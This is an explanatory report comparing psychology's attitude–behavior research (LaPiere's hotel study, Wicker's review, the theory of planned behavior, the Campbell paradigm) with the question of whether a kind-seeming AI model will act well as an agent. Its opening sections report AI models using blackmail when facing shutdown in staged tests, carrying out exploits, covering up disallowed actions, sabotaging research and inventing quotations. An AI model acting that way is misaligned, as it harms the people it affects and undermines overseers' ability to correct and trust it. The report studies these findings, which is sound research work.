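# Attitude–behavior gaps and the person–situation debate as a precedent for judging AI systems

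## Attitudes, traits and situations: the terms and the question

People who use AI systems often expect a model that talks kindly and states good values to also act well once it has tools and something is at stake. People make similar judgments about each other, and social scientists have tested such judgments since the 1930s. Some of their research concerns the attitude–behavior gap, a mismatch between what someone says they favor or would do and what they do. This work goes back to a study of hotels that the sociologist Richard LaPiere published in 1934. Other research belongs to the person–situation debate, which is about how much behavior depends on lasting traits and how much on current circumstances. The psychologist Walter Mischel started the debate in 1968 by arguing that behavior is too inconsistent for broad traits to explain much. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments supplied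 some of the best-known evidence that circumstances strongly affect behavior.

People who work on AI safety disagree about this expectation. The essay *Alignment will happen by default*, from late 2025, argues that existing methods will probably be enough to make AI systems follow their developers' intentions, partly because the models are "really nice and somewhat naive". One reader replied that models may behave very differently in chat and in coding work, so people who disagree about the models' honesty may be using them for different things. Another described asking a model for quotations from a long document and getting invented ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who posted as evhub (2025), judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported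 that Anthropic's model Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and had tried to cover up disallowed actions.

### Language models, assistants and agents

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how such a program becomes an assistant. In pre-training it learns to continue books, news articles, code and forum threads, and doing that well takes some understanding of the people in the text. In one example, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continues the story with him writing a lukewarm reference, which makes sense only given his motives. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate "personas".

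Next, in post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing replies that are helpful, accurate and thoughtful. The considerate manner a user sees is therefore partly something the developers trained for, in conversations much like the user's own.

A session is one continuous exchange in which a model can see everything said earlier. A persona prompt tells a model to speak and act as a described character, such as a patient nurse or a hard-nosed trader. An agent is a language model that acts through tools as well as replying in conversation. It works over many steps, searching files, running code and sending messages, then reading the results and continuing from there. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that users already discuss agents in terms of character, describing those that run on different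 models as distinct colleagues with more or less initiative, caution and willingness to push back.

### Three versions of the inference

The expectation that a kind model will act well runs together three inferences, which rest on different evidence and can fail separately.

One inference goes from stated attitudes to acts. An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, and psychologists usually measure it by what the person says. A model states an attitude when it tells a user that reading other people's mail is wrong. The corresponding behavior is whether it reads an open inbox that holds a password it needs. This inference also covers self-report, meaning what a person or model says about its own traits, values or likely actions.

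A user can also infer from a model's warm manner that it will behave well, even without any statement about its values. Warmth here means friendly, caring and empathetic language, whatever lies behind it. To infer honesty or restraint from warmth, the user must assume that these qualities occur together. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and psychologists call a person's set of them an implicit personality theory. The assumption can fail, since a clerk may be curt and still never cheat a customer.

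Inferring how someone will act in one setting from how they acted in another starts from better evidence, because the evidence is conduct. Suppose a model has refused, over thousands of conversations, to help anyone commit fraud, and the user concludes that it would not commit fraud as an agent in charge of someone's accounts. The doubt is whether its conduct would carry over to the new setting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios where they acted through tools and faced being shut down. Nearly all of their training in good conduct consisted of ordinary chat, which had been enough for models that people mainly talked to but was not enough for agents.

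Yet a different kind of chat training did carry over. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Misconduct in the staged agent scenarios fell from 22 percent to almost zero. Training on about ten thousand examples of a model behaving properly in scenarios closely resembling the tests had only reduced it to 15 percent. These results show how training in one setting affects conduct in another. They don't show whether models that behave better than others in chat also behave better than others with tools, which is how psychologists have usually framed the question about people.

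### Stability over time and consistency across situations

A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, such as honesty or shyness. A situation is the set of circumstances in which someone acts, including who is present, what they ask for, and what the person acting could gain or lose. Temporal stability is how much behavior in the same kind of situation repeats over time. Cross-situational consistency is how far those who show more of a behavior in one kind of situation also show more of it in another.

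Suppose two colleagues, Anna and Ben, have followed the same pattern every week for three years. At the Monday meeting, Anna hardly speaks and Ben talks a great deal. At Friday drinks, Anna does most of the talking and Ben listens. Their behavior is very stable over time, so anyone who has attended a few Monday meetings can predict how they will act at the next one. But their behavior there is a bad guide to Fridays. Someone who knew Anna only from meetings would wrongly call her a quiet person.

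People can act differently from one situation to another and still show cross-situational consistency, provided they keep their rank relative to one another. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder, compares a party with the queue at the Department of Motor Vehicles. Almost everybody talks more at the party, but the most talkative guest will probably also be the most talkative person in the queue. The difference between rank and level of behavior matters when choosing an AI system. The most honest of ten models in conversation may well also be the most honest when all ten work as agents. But if agent work makes all ten less honest, that model may still lie more often than the buyer can accept.

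Zhao and colleagues compute both kinds of consistency for agents, using records of 80 models doing 12 kinds of task. They first subtract each task's average effect on a behavior, leaving only how each model compares with the others. They check stability by randomly splitting a model's runs on one task in half and seeing whether the halves agree. They check consistency by seeing whether the models that score high on a behavior in one task also score high on it in another. They count a behavior as characteristic of the underlying model only if it reaches .70 for stability within a task and .30 for consistency across tasks, and if models differ enough on it to tell them apart.

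### Reading a correlation

Those thresholds are correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two measures rise and fall together. To compute it, a researcher converts each score to the number of standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) it lies above or below the average, multiplies each individual's two converted scores, and averages the products. Individuals who are above average on both measures or below average on both raise r, while those who are above on one and below on the other lower it. An r of 1 means that the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, so either score determines the other. An r of −1 means the same for a falling line. When r is near 0, a straight line is almost no help in predicting one score from the other.

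The value .30 has a history, because Mischel put the usual ceiling on correlations between personality and behavior at about .30, or .40 at most. Rosenthal (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, a paper with Donald Rubin, introduced a way to picture such numbers. Take 200 people and split them at the middle on a measure of honesty in one setting, which gives 100 high scorers and 100 low scorers. Do the same for honesty in another setting. With r = .30 the groups overlap like this:

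| | High in the other setting | Low in the other setting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 high scorers in one setting | 65 | 35 |
| 100 low scorers in one setting | 35 | 65 |

In *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, Randolph and Edmondson (2005) give the rule as .50 plus half of r for the high scorers and .50 minus half of r for the low scorers. If the two measures were unrelated, every cell would hold 50. With an r of .30, a person who bets that a high scorer in one setting will also score high in the other wins 65 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

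This reading is generous. The 65 and 35 are exact when researchers compute r on the high and low groups themselves, but more often they compute it on the full range of scores, and splitting the scores afterwards loses information. For bell-shaped scores, a formula in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) shows that a correlation of .30 falls to about .19 when both measures are split at the middle, which makes the division closer to 60 against 40. In a small sample, chance can hide even that difference. In MacCallum and colleagues' simulation of 50 cases with r = .30, 13 of the 25 high scorers on one measure were high on the other, and 12 were low.

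The table also assumes that half of the people count as high on each measure. Randolph and Edmondson report that Rosenthal conceded that a plain comparison of rates would work better when the split is very uneven. Serious misconduct by AI agents may be such a case. If it occurs in one run in a thousand, a correlation of .30 does not mean that a model that behaves well in conversation has a 35 percent chance of serious misconduct.

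Squaring r gives the share of variance accounted for. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, a measure of how much individuals differ. An r of .30 gives .09, so a straight-line prediction from one measure accounts for about 9 percent of the variance in the other. The remaining 91 percent reflects everything else, including measurement error. Randolph and Edmondson warn that squaring can make a useful effect look negligible. In their display, the benefit of psychotherapy, at r = .32, corresponds to 66 of 100 treated patients improving, compared with 34 of 100 untreated ones. The W. W. Norton chapter gives a comparison from outside psychology. The elevation of weather stations correlates at −.34 with their average daily temperature, and everyone accepts that it is colder at higher elevations.

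In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found an average correlation of .09 between models' descriptions of themselves and human ratings of their behavior, with a margin of error that includes zero. A correlation of that size explains less than 1 percent of the variance and corresponds to a split of roughly 55 against 45 in the binomial effect size display. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) likewise reports that models' self-described traits were stable but did not consistently predict what the models did in tasks.

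### Why people are the precedent

People developed their everyday ways of judging character by judging one another. English has 17,953 words for traits, according to the W. W. Norton chapter, and a user who calls a model kind, honest or careful is using some of them. Researchers have spent decades checking such judgments of people against how those people behave, and they disagree about the result. The psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett held that people see one another as more consistent than they are, and they called the habit of explaining behavior by personality the "fundamental attribution error". Funder replies that the effects of personality are large enough to perceive, and that ordinary intuitions about it are "entirely reasonable". Both sides can argue from measured correlations, but a user who forms an impression of a chatbot has no comparable record to rely on.

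A further reason depends on a theory from Marks and colleagues, who argue that post-training picks out and refines one of the many characters a model has learned from text. Because much of that text is about human beings, they argue, reasoning about an assistant as one would about a person often works. Part of their evidence is that models trained to write insecure code then expressed wishes to harm people. Someone who slips flaws into another person's program is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways, and training shifted the models toward that kind of character. If the theory is right, kindness in conversation should be some evidence of kindness elsewhere.

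Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. A finding by Kutasov and colleagues suggests one way the good character can fail to carry over. In a staged test of whether a model would sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

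## LaPiere's hotel study and Wicker's review

Before his hotel study, LaPiere tried to study racial prejudice by questioning people in France and England during ordinary conversation in the late 1920s. One question was whether they would let a Black person live in their home. According to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Frankfurt, nearly four in five of the French and about one in five of the English said they would. LaPiere then looked at hotel policies, reasoning that a hotel would lose money by offending most of its customers. More English than French hotels had policies excluding guests who were not white, which was consistent with the answers he had collected. But a policy, like an answer to a question, only states what someone would do, and he had not observed how hotels treated these guests when they arrived.

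LaPiere came across the difference by accident. While traveling with a young Chinese couple, he stopped at the best hotel in a small town known for hostility to Asians, and the clerk gave them rooms without hesitation. Two months later he telephoned the same hotel to ask whether it would accommodate an important Chinese gentleman, and was told no.

### The journeys and the letter

Between 1930 and 1932 LaPiere traveled widely across the United States with the couple. *Attitudes vs. Actions* (Fetter-Vorm, 2017), an illustrated feature in Stanford's alumni magazine, describes them as two Chinese students. At the time, Chinese people in the United States faced restrictions on immigration, land ownership and interracial marriage. The group visited 251 establishments: 67 hotels, auto camps or tourist homes, and 184 restaurants or cafes. Without telling the couple, LaPiere kept notes on how staff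 treated them. One auto camp, which he called "rather inferior", turned them away. Every other place served them, and in 72 of the restaurants and cafes he judged that they were treated better than ordinary customers.

About six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to the establishment and asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" About half of the places replied. Of the 128 replies, 118 (92 percent) said no and nine were unsure. The only yes came from a woman who ran a small auto camp, and she included a chatty letter about the nice visit she'd had from a Chinese gentleman and his wife the summer before.

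LaPiere also wanted to know whether the visits themselves had affected the answers. Other customers might have complained afterwards, for example, and led an owner to refuse Chinese guests in future. He therefore collected 128 replies from similar places that the party had not visited. According to the Frankfurt slides, 113 said no, 14 were unsure and one said yes. The share saying no was 88 percent, compared with 92 percent among the places visited, too small a difference to suggest that the visits had turned owners against Chinese guests.

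### What the design leaves open

Half of the owners never replied, and those who objected to Chinese guests may have been more likely to answer, so the mismatch may be smaller than it appears. But even if every owner who didn't reply would have said yes, LaPiere would still have 118 written refusals, and at most one of them could have come from a place that had refused the couple in person.

A harder objection to answer is that the courtesy and the refusal may have come from different people. A waiter or desk clerk dealt with the couple, while an owner or manager probably opened the mail. If so, neither person necessarily acted inconsistently. LaPiere could not tell how often this happened. The mismatch is certain only for establishments, while the later research is about individuals.

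The owners who got the letter and the clerks who met the couple were also responding to different things. LaPiere's letter asked about "members of the Chinese race", so the owner had to rely on whatever that phrase brought to mind in 1931. The clerk met two people whom LaPiere described as charming, well dressed and good at smiling, and who spoke English without an accent. LaPiere, an educated white man, was usually with them, although staff served the couple 31 times in his absence. The psychologist Icek Ajzen and his colleagues objected in 1970 that a fair question would have described all of this. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that refusing by letter is easier than refusing face to face, so the same mild prejudice could lead someone to refuse the couple by letter and accept them in person.

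Details of this kind can change people's answers even when a study doesn't measure behavior. In *Attitudes vs. Actions Versus Attitudes vs. Attitudes*, the sociologist Howard Schuman reported a 1969 survey that asked 640 white residents of Detroit about racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 percent agreed with discrimination in principle, but 41 percent agreed with it if the harmony of the firm required it, and 52 percent if most of the white workers favored it. So the same person can answer a question about a principle and a question about a case quite differently in the same interview. This could explain some of the gap between the replies to LaPiere's letters and what happened on his visits.

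LaPiere's study also has a statistical limit. As with the party and the queue, a whole group can shift its behavior while its members keep their rank. LaPiere's data show a very large shift, since nearly everyone refused on paper and nearly everyone accepted in person. But they contain almost no information about rank, because a correlation needs differences between individuals on both measures, and there was only one acceptance on paper and one refusal in person. The more prejudiced owners may well have been more likely to turn away a shabbier couple, or one traveling alone, but the study could not have detected this.

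Nobody is likely to settle these points by repeating the study. A 2010 commentary, *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study*, says it can't be replicated today. Neither the couple nor the staff had agreed to take part, and attitudes have changed since the 1930s.

### What LaPiere himself concluded

Textbooks often say the study showed that attitudes do not affect behavior. Frymier and Nadler (2017), in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, write that LaPiere "concluded that attitudes did not influence behavior". Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that this common reading is wrong. LaPiere defined an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way. By that definition, the owners showed their real attitude toward a couple like this one in the lobby, and it was fairly friendly. The discrepancy he found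 was between this attitude and their answers to a questionnaire.

LaPiere wrote that a questionnaire obtains only "a verbal reaction to an entirely symbolic situation". In his view, the answer might indicate what the person would do in the real situation, but nothing guaranteed that it would. He was criticizing social scientists' growing habit of handing out questionnaires and treating the results as facts about conduct. He thought a shrewd guess about something important was worth more than an exact measurement of something irrelevant. By 1969 he had decided that the study had failed in its purpose, since it "did nothing to discourage the development of the paper-and-pencil tests".

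Some researchers still agree with him. In *Not all attitudes are created equal*, Sechrest (2010) says that the usual puzzle about attitudes and behavior is badly framed, because researchers can only infer attitudes from behavior, and filling in a form is also behavior. Jerolmack and a fellow sociologist (2014) argue that what people report about themselves has limited value for explaining what they do, because people work out their actions with others, in particular circumstances that an interview leaves out.

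The dispute over what LaPiere found is partly about the word "attitude". If an attitude is what someone says on a form, he found a gap between attitude and behavior, but if it is a readiness to act, he found that the form was a bad measure of attitudes. Under either definition, the form is a poor guide to what will happen at the front desk. Most later psychologists have defined an attitude as an evaluation, as this report does. By that standard LaPiere did not quite ask about attitudes, because he asked the owners what they would do.

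The owners in LaPiere's study wrote hostile letters, but their staff behaved well. People who worry about language models expect the reverse, that a model will talk decently and later act harmfully. The study is evidence that words can be a poor guide to acts, but not that kind words tend to hide bad conduct. More recent research on race is a better comparison for that worry. According to the Frankfurt slides, many white people have said since the 1980s that they are not prejudiced, while field studies still find landlords discriminating against applicants with Arab or Black names.

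### Measuring the same people twice

To find out whether individuals act on their attitudes, researchers have to measure attitude and behavior in the same person. Stephen Corey did this in 1937 with cheating. He gave 67 students a questionnaire about honesty in examinations and a series of short tests. He secretly marked the tests, then let the students mark their own, and measured cheating by the points each student added. The correlation between attitude and cheating was .02. Armitage and Christian (2003), in *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, point out that Corey's attitude scale was highly reliable, so careless measurement of the attitude doesn't explain the result. Corey thought that cheating depended much more on how well students had prepared than on their stated opinions about it.

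Corey's study is closer than LaPiere's to the worry about AI because its subjects condemned cheating and then cheated when it benefited them. But it had only 67 subjects, and in a sample that small, a true correlation of .25 could come out near zero by chance. Corey's result therefore rules out a strong relationship between attitude and behavior, but not a modest one.

Melvin DeFleur and Frank Westie found more agreement between attitudes and behavior in 1958. They gave a questionnaire about race to 250 white students and chose 23 from the most prejudiced quarter and 23 from the least prejudiced. Then they asked each of them to pose for a photograph with a Black person of the opposite sex and to sign a form with a separate line for each use of the picture. The uses ranged from a laboratory experiment that only sociologists would see to a national publicity campaign for racial integration.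 Fourteen of the 23 less prejudiced students signed for more than the average level of exposure, compared with 5 of the 23 more prejudiced students.

Fourteen of the 46 students acted against the attitude they had stated, nine by backing away from the photograph and five by agreeing to more than their answers suggested. These figures give a correlation of about .40, well above Corey's, though readers have often taken them as one more failure of attitudes to predict behavior. Part of the correlation comes from leaving out the middle half of the class, whose views were mildest, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would be in the whole class.

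Lawrence Linn used a similar photograph in 1965, with white women as his subjects. He first asked them whether they would hypothetically be interested in posing with a Black man for a picture that would circulate widely. Later they got what seemed to be a real request from a program for racial integration. Kruglanski, Baldner and colleagues (2018), in *A new perspective on the attitude-behavior relation*, report that 59 percent of the women responded differently the second time, and that the discrepancy was greatest among those who had expressed more positive attitudes. People fear this pattern in friendly AI systems, but some of it is arithmetic, since a woman who had agreed to everything in the hypothetical case could only move down. Kruglanski and colleagues add that such a picture could be dangerous for both people in it, and would probably have lowered the woman's social standing.

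Dean's 1958 study of factory workers shows a different problem, which is that an attitude almost everybody holds can't be used to predict who will act. About 80 percent of the workers attended no union meetings, and 91 percent of those who stayed away had a favorable attitude toward the union. A buyer comparing AI models would have the same problem if all of them gave answers opposing fraud. The workers differed more in their beliefs about results. Of those who attended, 69 percent thought that conditions had improved since the union arrived, compared with 37 percent of those who didn't attend.

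### Wicker's review

By the mid-1960s, the evidence consisted of scattered small studies with very different results. In a 1963 address, published as *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, the psychologist Leon Festinger complained that although people think of attitudes as tendencies to act, only a few studies had looked at whether changing someone's attitude changes what they do afterwards.

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies that had measured both an attitude and an overt act for each individual. He excluded studies that relied on people's recollections of their own behavior. LaPiere's hotel study could not have qualified, because it did not measure both for the same individuals. The studies Wicker reviewed covered attitudes toward jobs, Black people and other minorities, breastfeeding and a number of other subjects. The correlations between attitudes and acts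 were rarely above .30 and often close to zero, though a few were as high as .60. Armitage and Christian put the average at .15.

In the binomial effect size display, a correlation of .15 means that about 58 of the 100 people with the more favorable attitude act favorably, compared with 42 of the other 100. Wicker thought it "considerably more likely" that attitudes would be unrelated or only slightly related to behavior than closely related to it. He suggested reasons such as competing motives, a lack of skills, the presence of other people and unforeseen events.

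Critics objected that Wicker had relied mainly on laboratory experiments, where behavior may be artificial. Frymier and Nadler cite voting as a counterexample, since surveys had found that attitudes toward candidates were closely related to people's votes. The objection is fair about voting, but it can't explain all of the low correlations. Dean's workers, for example, were deciding whether to go to real meetings. Wicker also drew on Victor Vroom's summary of 15 studies that compared employees' attitudes toward their work with their employers' ratings of their performance. The overall correlation was .14, and one unusually high result of doubtful validity had helped raise it to that level.

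A more serious weakness of the job studies is that they compared an attitude toward one thing with behavior toward another. Someone may like a job because the hours are short and the colleagues are pleasant, and neither is a reason to work harder. A low correlation between liking a job and doing it well is therefore very little evidence about whether people do what they say they favor. Several other studies in Wicker's review have the same defect, including those that compared a general opinion of a minority group with one particular act. Ajzen and Martin Fishbein later developed this point into the principle of compatibility, according to which a statement predicts an act best when both concern the same target, action, context and time.

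Wicker was right about the studies he had, but his average combined fair tests of whether people act on their attitudes with tests that were very unlikely to show that they do. Armitage and Christian treat the review as the point when social psychologists shifted their interest from whether attitudes predict behavior to when they do.

### Later averages, and why they are higher

Schuman and Michael Johnson were less pessimistic in the next large review, *Attitudes and behavior* (1976). They found that most studies gave positive results, large enough to suggest that attitudes have an important influence on what people do. But they warned that the results were too small for questionnaire answers to replace watching behavior.

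In 1995, Stephen Kraus averaged the results of 88 studies in which researchers had measured attitudes before behavior. The average correlation was .38. In the display, this is 69 people in 100 against 31, and it accounts for about 14 percent of the variance, compared with about 2 percent for Wicker's .15. Other meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, have found similar correlations. In *The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency* (1993), Wallace reviewed 240 studies going back to 1937 and found a correlation of .42 for the published ones. He and his colleagues later analyzed 797 studies in *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) and found a correlation of .41 for behavior of average difficulty under average social pressure.

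Much of the rise in the correlation from .15 to around .40 came about because researchers after Wicker increasingly asked people about the exact behavior they were going to observe. Kraus isolated this effect in eight studies that had measured both a general and a specific attitude and compared each with the same behavior. The general attitudes correlated with the behavior at .13, close to Wicker's average, and the specific ones at .54. The people and their behavior were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from what the researchers had asked.

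The choice of behavior also matters. The 2005 analysis found that attitudes predict behavior less well when an act is difficult or when people feel social pressure to perform it. For acts one standard deviation above average in both difficulty and social pressure, the correlation fell from .41 to .30. Studies of voting will therefore produce a higher average correlation than studies of being photographed for an integration campaign in the 1960s, even if the researchers ask equally good questions in both. Publication probably raises the average too, since journals have tended to prefer positive results and Wallace's .42 covers only published studies.

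The average correlation of .38 or .41 therefore depends on which questions and acts psychologists happened to study. Correlations are lower for some of the acts that matter most for judging character. *How Affectively-Based and Cognitively-Based Attitudes Drive Intergroup Behaviours* cites a meta-analytic correlation of .32 for discrimination against other groups, which was LaPiere's subject. Wallace found that attitudes were better at predicting whether people would approach or avoid something than whether they would help or harm someone.

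## When people's statements predict their actions

Psychologists have two main explanations for why some statements predict actions much better than others. A statement predicts an action well when both concern the same thing, and poorly when the action is much harder than making the statement.

### Matching the statement to the act

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, divided every act into four elements: what the person does (the action), toward whom or what (the target), in what setting (the context) and when (the time). An attitude has the same four elements, though people often leave some open. LaPiere's letter specified the action (accepting someone as a guest) and the context (the owner's establishment). But it left the time open, and its target was a whole people, while the clerk dealt with one couple. Ajzen and Fishbein reviewed existing research and found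 strong relations between attitudes and behavior only when the two had at least the same target and action.

Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard showed the effect in 1979 by asking women a series of increasingly exact questions and then finding out whether they used contraceptive pills over the next two years. The women's attitude toward birth control in general correlated with pill use at only .08, according to Armitage and Christian, while their most specific attitude correlated with it at .57. The questions in between gave intermediate results:

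| Attitude toward | Correlation with pill use |
|---|---|
| birth control | .08 |
| birth control pills | .32 |
| using birth control pills | .53 |
| using birth control pills during the next two years | .57 |

A woman can strongly favor birth control but use a method other than the pill, or want a child that year, so the .08 doesn't mean that these women ignored their own opinions. Most of the improvement came from naming the pill and then the act of using it, which fits Ajzen and Fishbein's emphasis on target and action. Adding the time period made little difference.

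The principle of compatibility also implies that researchers should compare a general attitude with a general pattern of behavior. *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries* argues that measuring people's commitment to protecting the environment requires looking at many acts, such as cycling, recycling cardboard, avoiding meat and doing without a car. Any one of these is a poor test because people have other reasons for it. Kaiser and Brüggemann (2025), in *Uncovering the relevance of reasons for behavior*, make this point about the attitude–behavior gap as a whole. Some people cycle to protect the environment and others to save money, so environmental concern can be the reason some people cycle even if it explains little of the variance in cycling.

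Matching questions more closely to the behavior they are meant to predict helps more when the original mismatch is larger. *A Meta-Analysis of the Theory of Reasoned Action* (Schulze and Wittmann, 2003) reanalyzed 27 studies and found that better matching had a consistent but fairly small effect. This may be because researchers who use the theory already try to match their questions to the behavior, which leaves little mismatch to correct.

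Exact questions also have a drawback, because knowing that a woman means to take the pill for the next two years lets us predict almost nothing else she will do. People who judge character want to know how someone will act in situations nobody has thought to ask about, so they have to rely on general statements. When a user expects a chatbot to report a failed task truthfully because it endorsed honesty, the user is relying on a statement closer to Davidson and Jaccard's first question than to their last.

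### The theory of planned behavior

Fishbein and Ajzen built the idea of matching into a theory of how people decide what to do. In their theory of reasoned action, from 1975, the immediate cause of an act is the intention to perform it. The intention depends on the person's attitude toward performing the act and on the subjective norm, which is what the person believes that important others want. Schulze and Wittmann write this as

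B ~ I = w₁A + w₂N

where B is the behavior, I the intention, A the attitude toward the act and N the subjective norm. The weights w₁ and w₂ show how much each one counts, and researchers estimate them from the data for each kind of behavior.

In this theory, a person judges each consequence of an act that comes to mind by how likely it is and how good or bad it would be. Their attitude toward the act is the sum of the products of these two ratings. For example, one of the factory workers in Dean's study, who mostly liked their union but skipped its meetings, might be 80 percent sure that a meeting will use up his evening, which he rates at −2, and 20 percent sure that it will lead to better pay, which he rates at +3. The sum is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1, so his attitude toward going to the meeting is unfavorable even if he thinks well of the union.

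The theory of reasoned action works best for acts that people can perform simply by deciding to. Ajzen later added perceived behavioral control, meaning how easy or hard people think an act will be for them, and called the result the theory of planned behavior. Perceived control can affect behavior in two ways. People seldom intend to do what they think they can't, and if they are right about the obstacles, those obstacles will stop some of the people who do intend to act.

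In 2001, Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner combined 185 studies of the theory of planned behavior and found an average correlation of .47 between intention and behavior. In a binomial effect size display, which compares two groups of 100 people, about 74 of those with stronger intentions would act, compared with 26 of those with weaker intentions. Armitage and Christian report that the theory, with perceived control included, accounted for 27 percent of the variance in behavior and 39 percent of the variance in intentions. Schulze and Wittmann list other meta-analyses with average intention–behavior correlations from .41 to .62. They also cite a meta-analysis of health studies in which adding perceived control to intention improved the prediction of behavior in only about half of the studies.

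Some of the theory of planned behavior's predictive success comes from relying on people's own reports of what they did. Armitage and Conner found that the theory explained 31 percent of the variance in self-reported behavior but only 21 percent when researchers had observed or recorded the behavior. People who have just stated an intention may remember their actions as closer to it than they were.

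A correlation of .47 also doesn't show that intentions cause behavior to that extent. Someone who has gone running every Sunday for years will intend to run next Sunday and will run, but habit may be responsible for both. Experiments are a better test because they raise one group's intentions and then compare its behavior with a control group's. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 such experiments. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and behavior changed by 0.36. Webb and Sheeran concluded that intentions affect behavior much less than the correlational studies had suggested.

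Webb and Sheeran's conclusion depends on how one interprets the correlation of .47 between intentions and behavior. The difference they found in behavior, 0.36 standard deviations between two groups, is equivalent to a correlation of only about .18. But the experiments had raised intentions by only 0.66 standard deviations. If the whole correlation were causal, that rise would change behavior by about 0.31, which is close to what they found. On either reading, persuading people to intend something changes their behavior about half as much as it changes their intentions. The effect was smaller still where people had little control over the act or where habits could form.

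### Words and deeds on one scale of difficulty

The theory of planned behavior treats an attitude as one of several causes of an act. Campbell had proposed a simpler idea in 1963, that words and deeds express a single disposition and differ in how hard they are to carry out. The psychologist Florian Kaiser and his colleagues revived this idea in 2010 and named it the Campbell paradigm.

Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, explain Campbell's argument by comparison with a mathematics test that has questions on addition, multiplication and integration. A student who can add but can't integrate isn't being inconsistent, since integration is harder. Likewise, Campbell saw no inconsistency in owners who refused Chinese guests by letter but accepted them in person, since refusing someone in person is harder.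 Owners would be inconsistent if they turned Chinese guests away in person and then wrote to say that such guests were welcome.

The behavioral cost of an act is whatever makes it harder to perform. Kaiser and Wilson include effort, time, money, personal sacrifice and the breaking of social norms. Kaiser, Arnold and Otto (2014), in *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily*, give the relation between disposition and cost as a formula:

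ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Here p is the probability that a particular person performs a particular act, θ (theta) is the strength of the person's disposition, and δ (delta) is the difficulty of the act. The odds of the act are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 80 percent gives odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. When disposition and difficulty are equal, the log-odds are 0 and the person acts half the time. The probability is 88 percent when disposition exceeds difficulty by two units, and 12 percent when it falls short by two units. Each additional unit of difficulty divides the odds by about 2.7.

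Organ donation shows how much small obstacles can matter. Kaiser and colleagues report that about 90 percent of people remain donors where they are enrolled unless they object. Where people have to volunteer, about 10 percent do, and if everyone had to send back a card with a decision, about 30 percent would be expected to agree. Treating the public as one average person gives log-odds of donating of about 2.2, −2.2 and −0.8, respectively. Volunteering is therefore about 4.4 units harder than not objecting, although both make a person a donor. The added difficulty includes deciding, finding a mailbox and departing from what most people seem to do.

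The same calculation works for LaPiere's figures. By letter, 118 establishments refused and 10 did not, which gives odds of 11.8 to 1 and log-odds of about 2.5. In person, one refused and 250 did not, so the log-odds are about −5.5. The difference is 8. A single disposition of 2.5 fits both results if refusing has a difficulty of 0 by letter and 8 in person. On this account, the results don't require anyone to have changed their mind about Chinese guests between the visit and the letter.

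### Testing the idea

That result does not support Campbell's view, because the formula can be made to fit any two percentages. If 8 percent of the owners had refused by letter and nearly all had refused in person, the formula would fit equally well, with refusing by letter as the harder act. LaPiere's data contain no independent evidence that refusing in person is harder by 8 units rather than 3. Kaiser and colleagues accept the general point and write that people's attitudes toward organ donation can hardly be measured accurately from two behaviors alone.

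Comparisons between places have a similar problem. Kaiser and colleagues report that about 2 percent of drivers in Eindhoven switched off their engines at red lights, compared with 41 percent in Zürich. They attribute this partly to switching off being less convenient in Eindhoven, because Dutch traffic lights at the time gave no yellow warning before turning green. But the figures would look the same if people in Zürich cared more about clean air.

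The formula can be tested when the same people have the chance to perform many acts. With 100 people and 20 acts, it has to explain 2,000 results using one disposition for each person and one difficulty for each act, which is only 119 free numbers once one act is chosen as the zero point. It also requires the acts to have the same order of difficulty for everyone. It would fail if many people gave up their cars for the environment but didn't recycle paper.

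Campbell originally wanted a stricter rule, under which anyone who performs a hard act must also perform every easier one. People never fit this rule perfectly, so Kaiser and his colleagues replaced it with the formula above, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had developed for scoring tests. The formula gives probabilities, so it allows for some lapses. Kaiser and his colleagues say it describes about 95 percent of people in studies of environmental attitudes.

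Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel, in *How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude*, tested whether words and deeds belong on one scale. In the German state of Saxony-Anhalt, 787 people answered 50 questionnaire items about what they had done for the environment and 48 about what they thought of the same acts, whether others expected these acts of them and whether they intended to do them. After correction for measurement error, the two sets correlated at .83, so people who said more in favor of these acts also tended to report doing more of them. But when the researchers split the items into two halves that each mixed opinions and deeds, the halves correlated at .94. The difference suggests that opinions and reported deeds are not quite the same.

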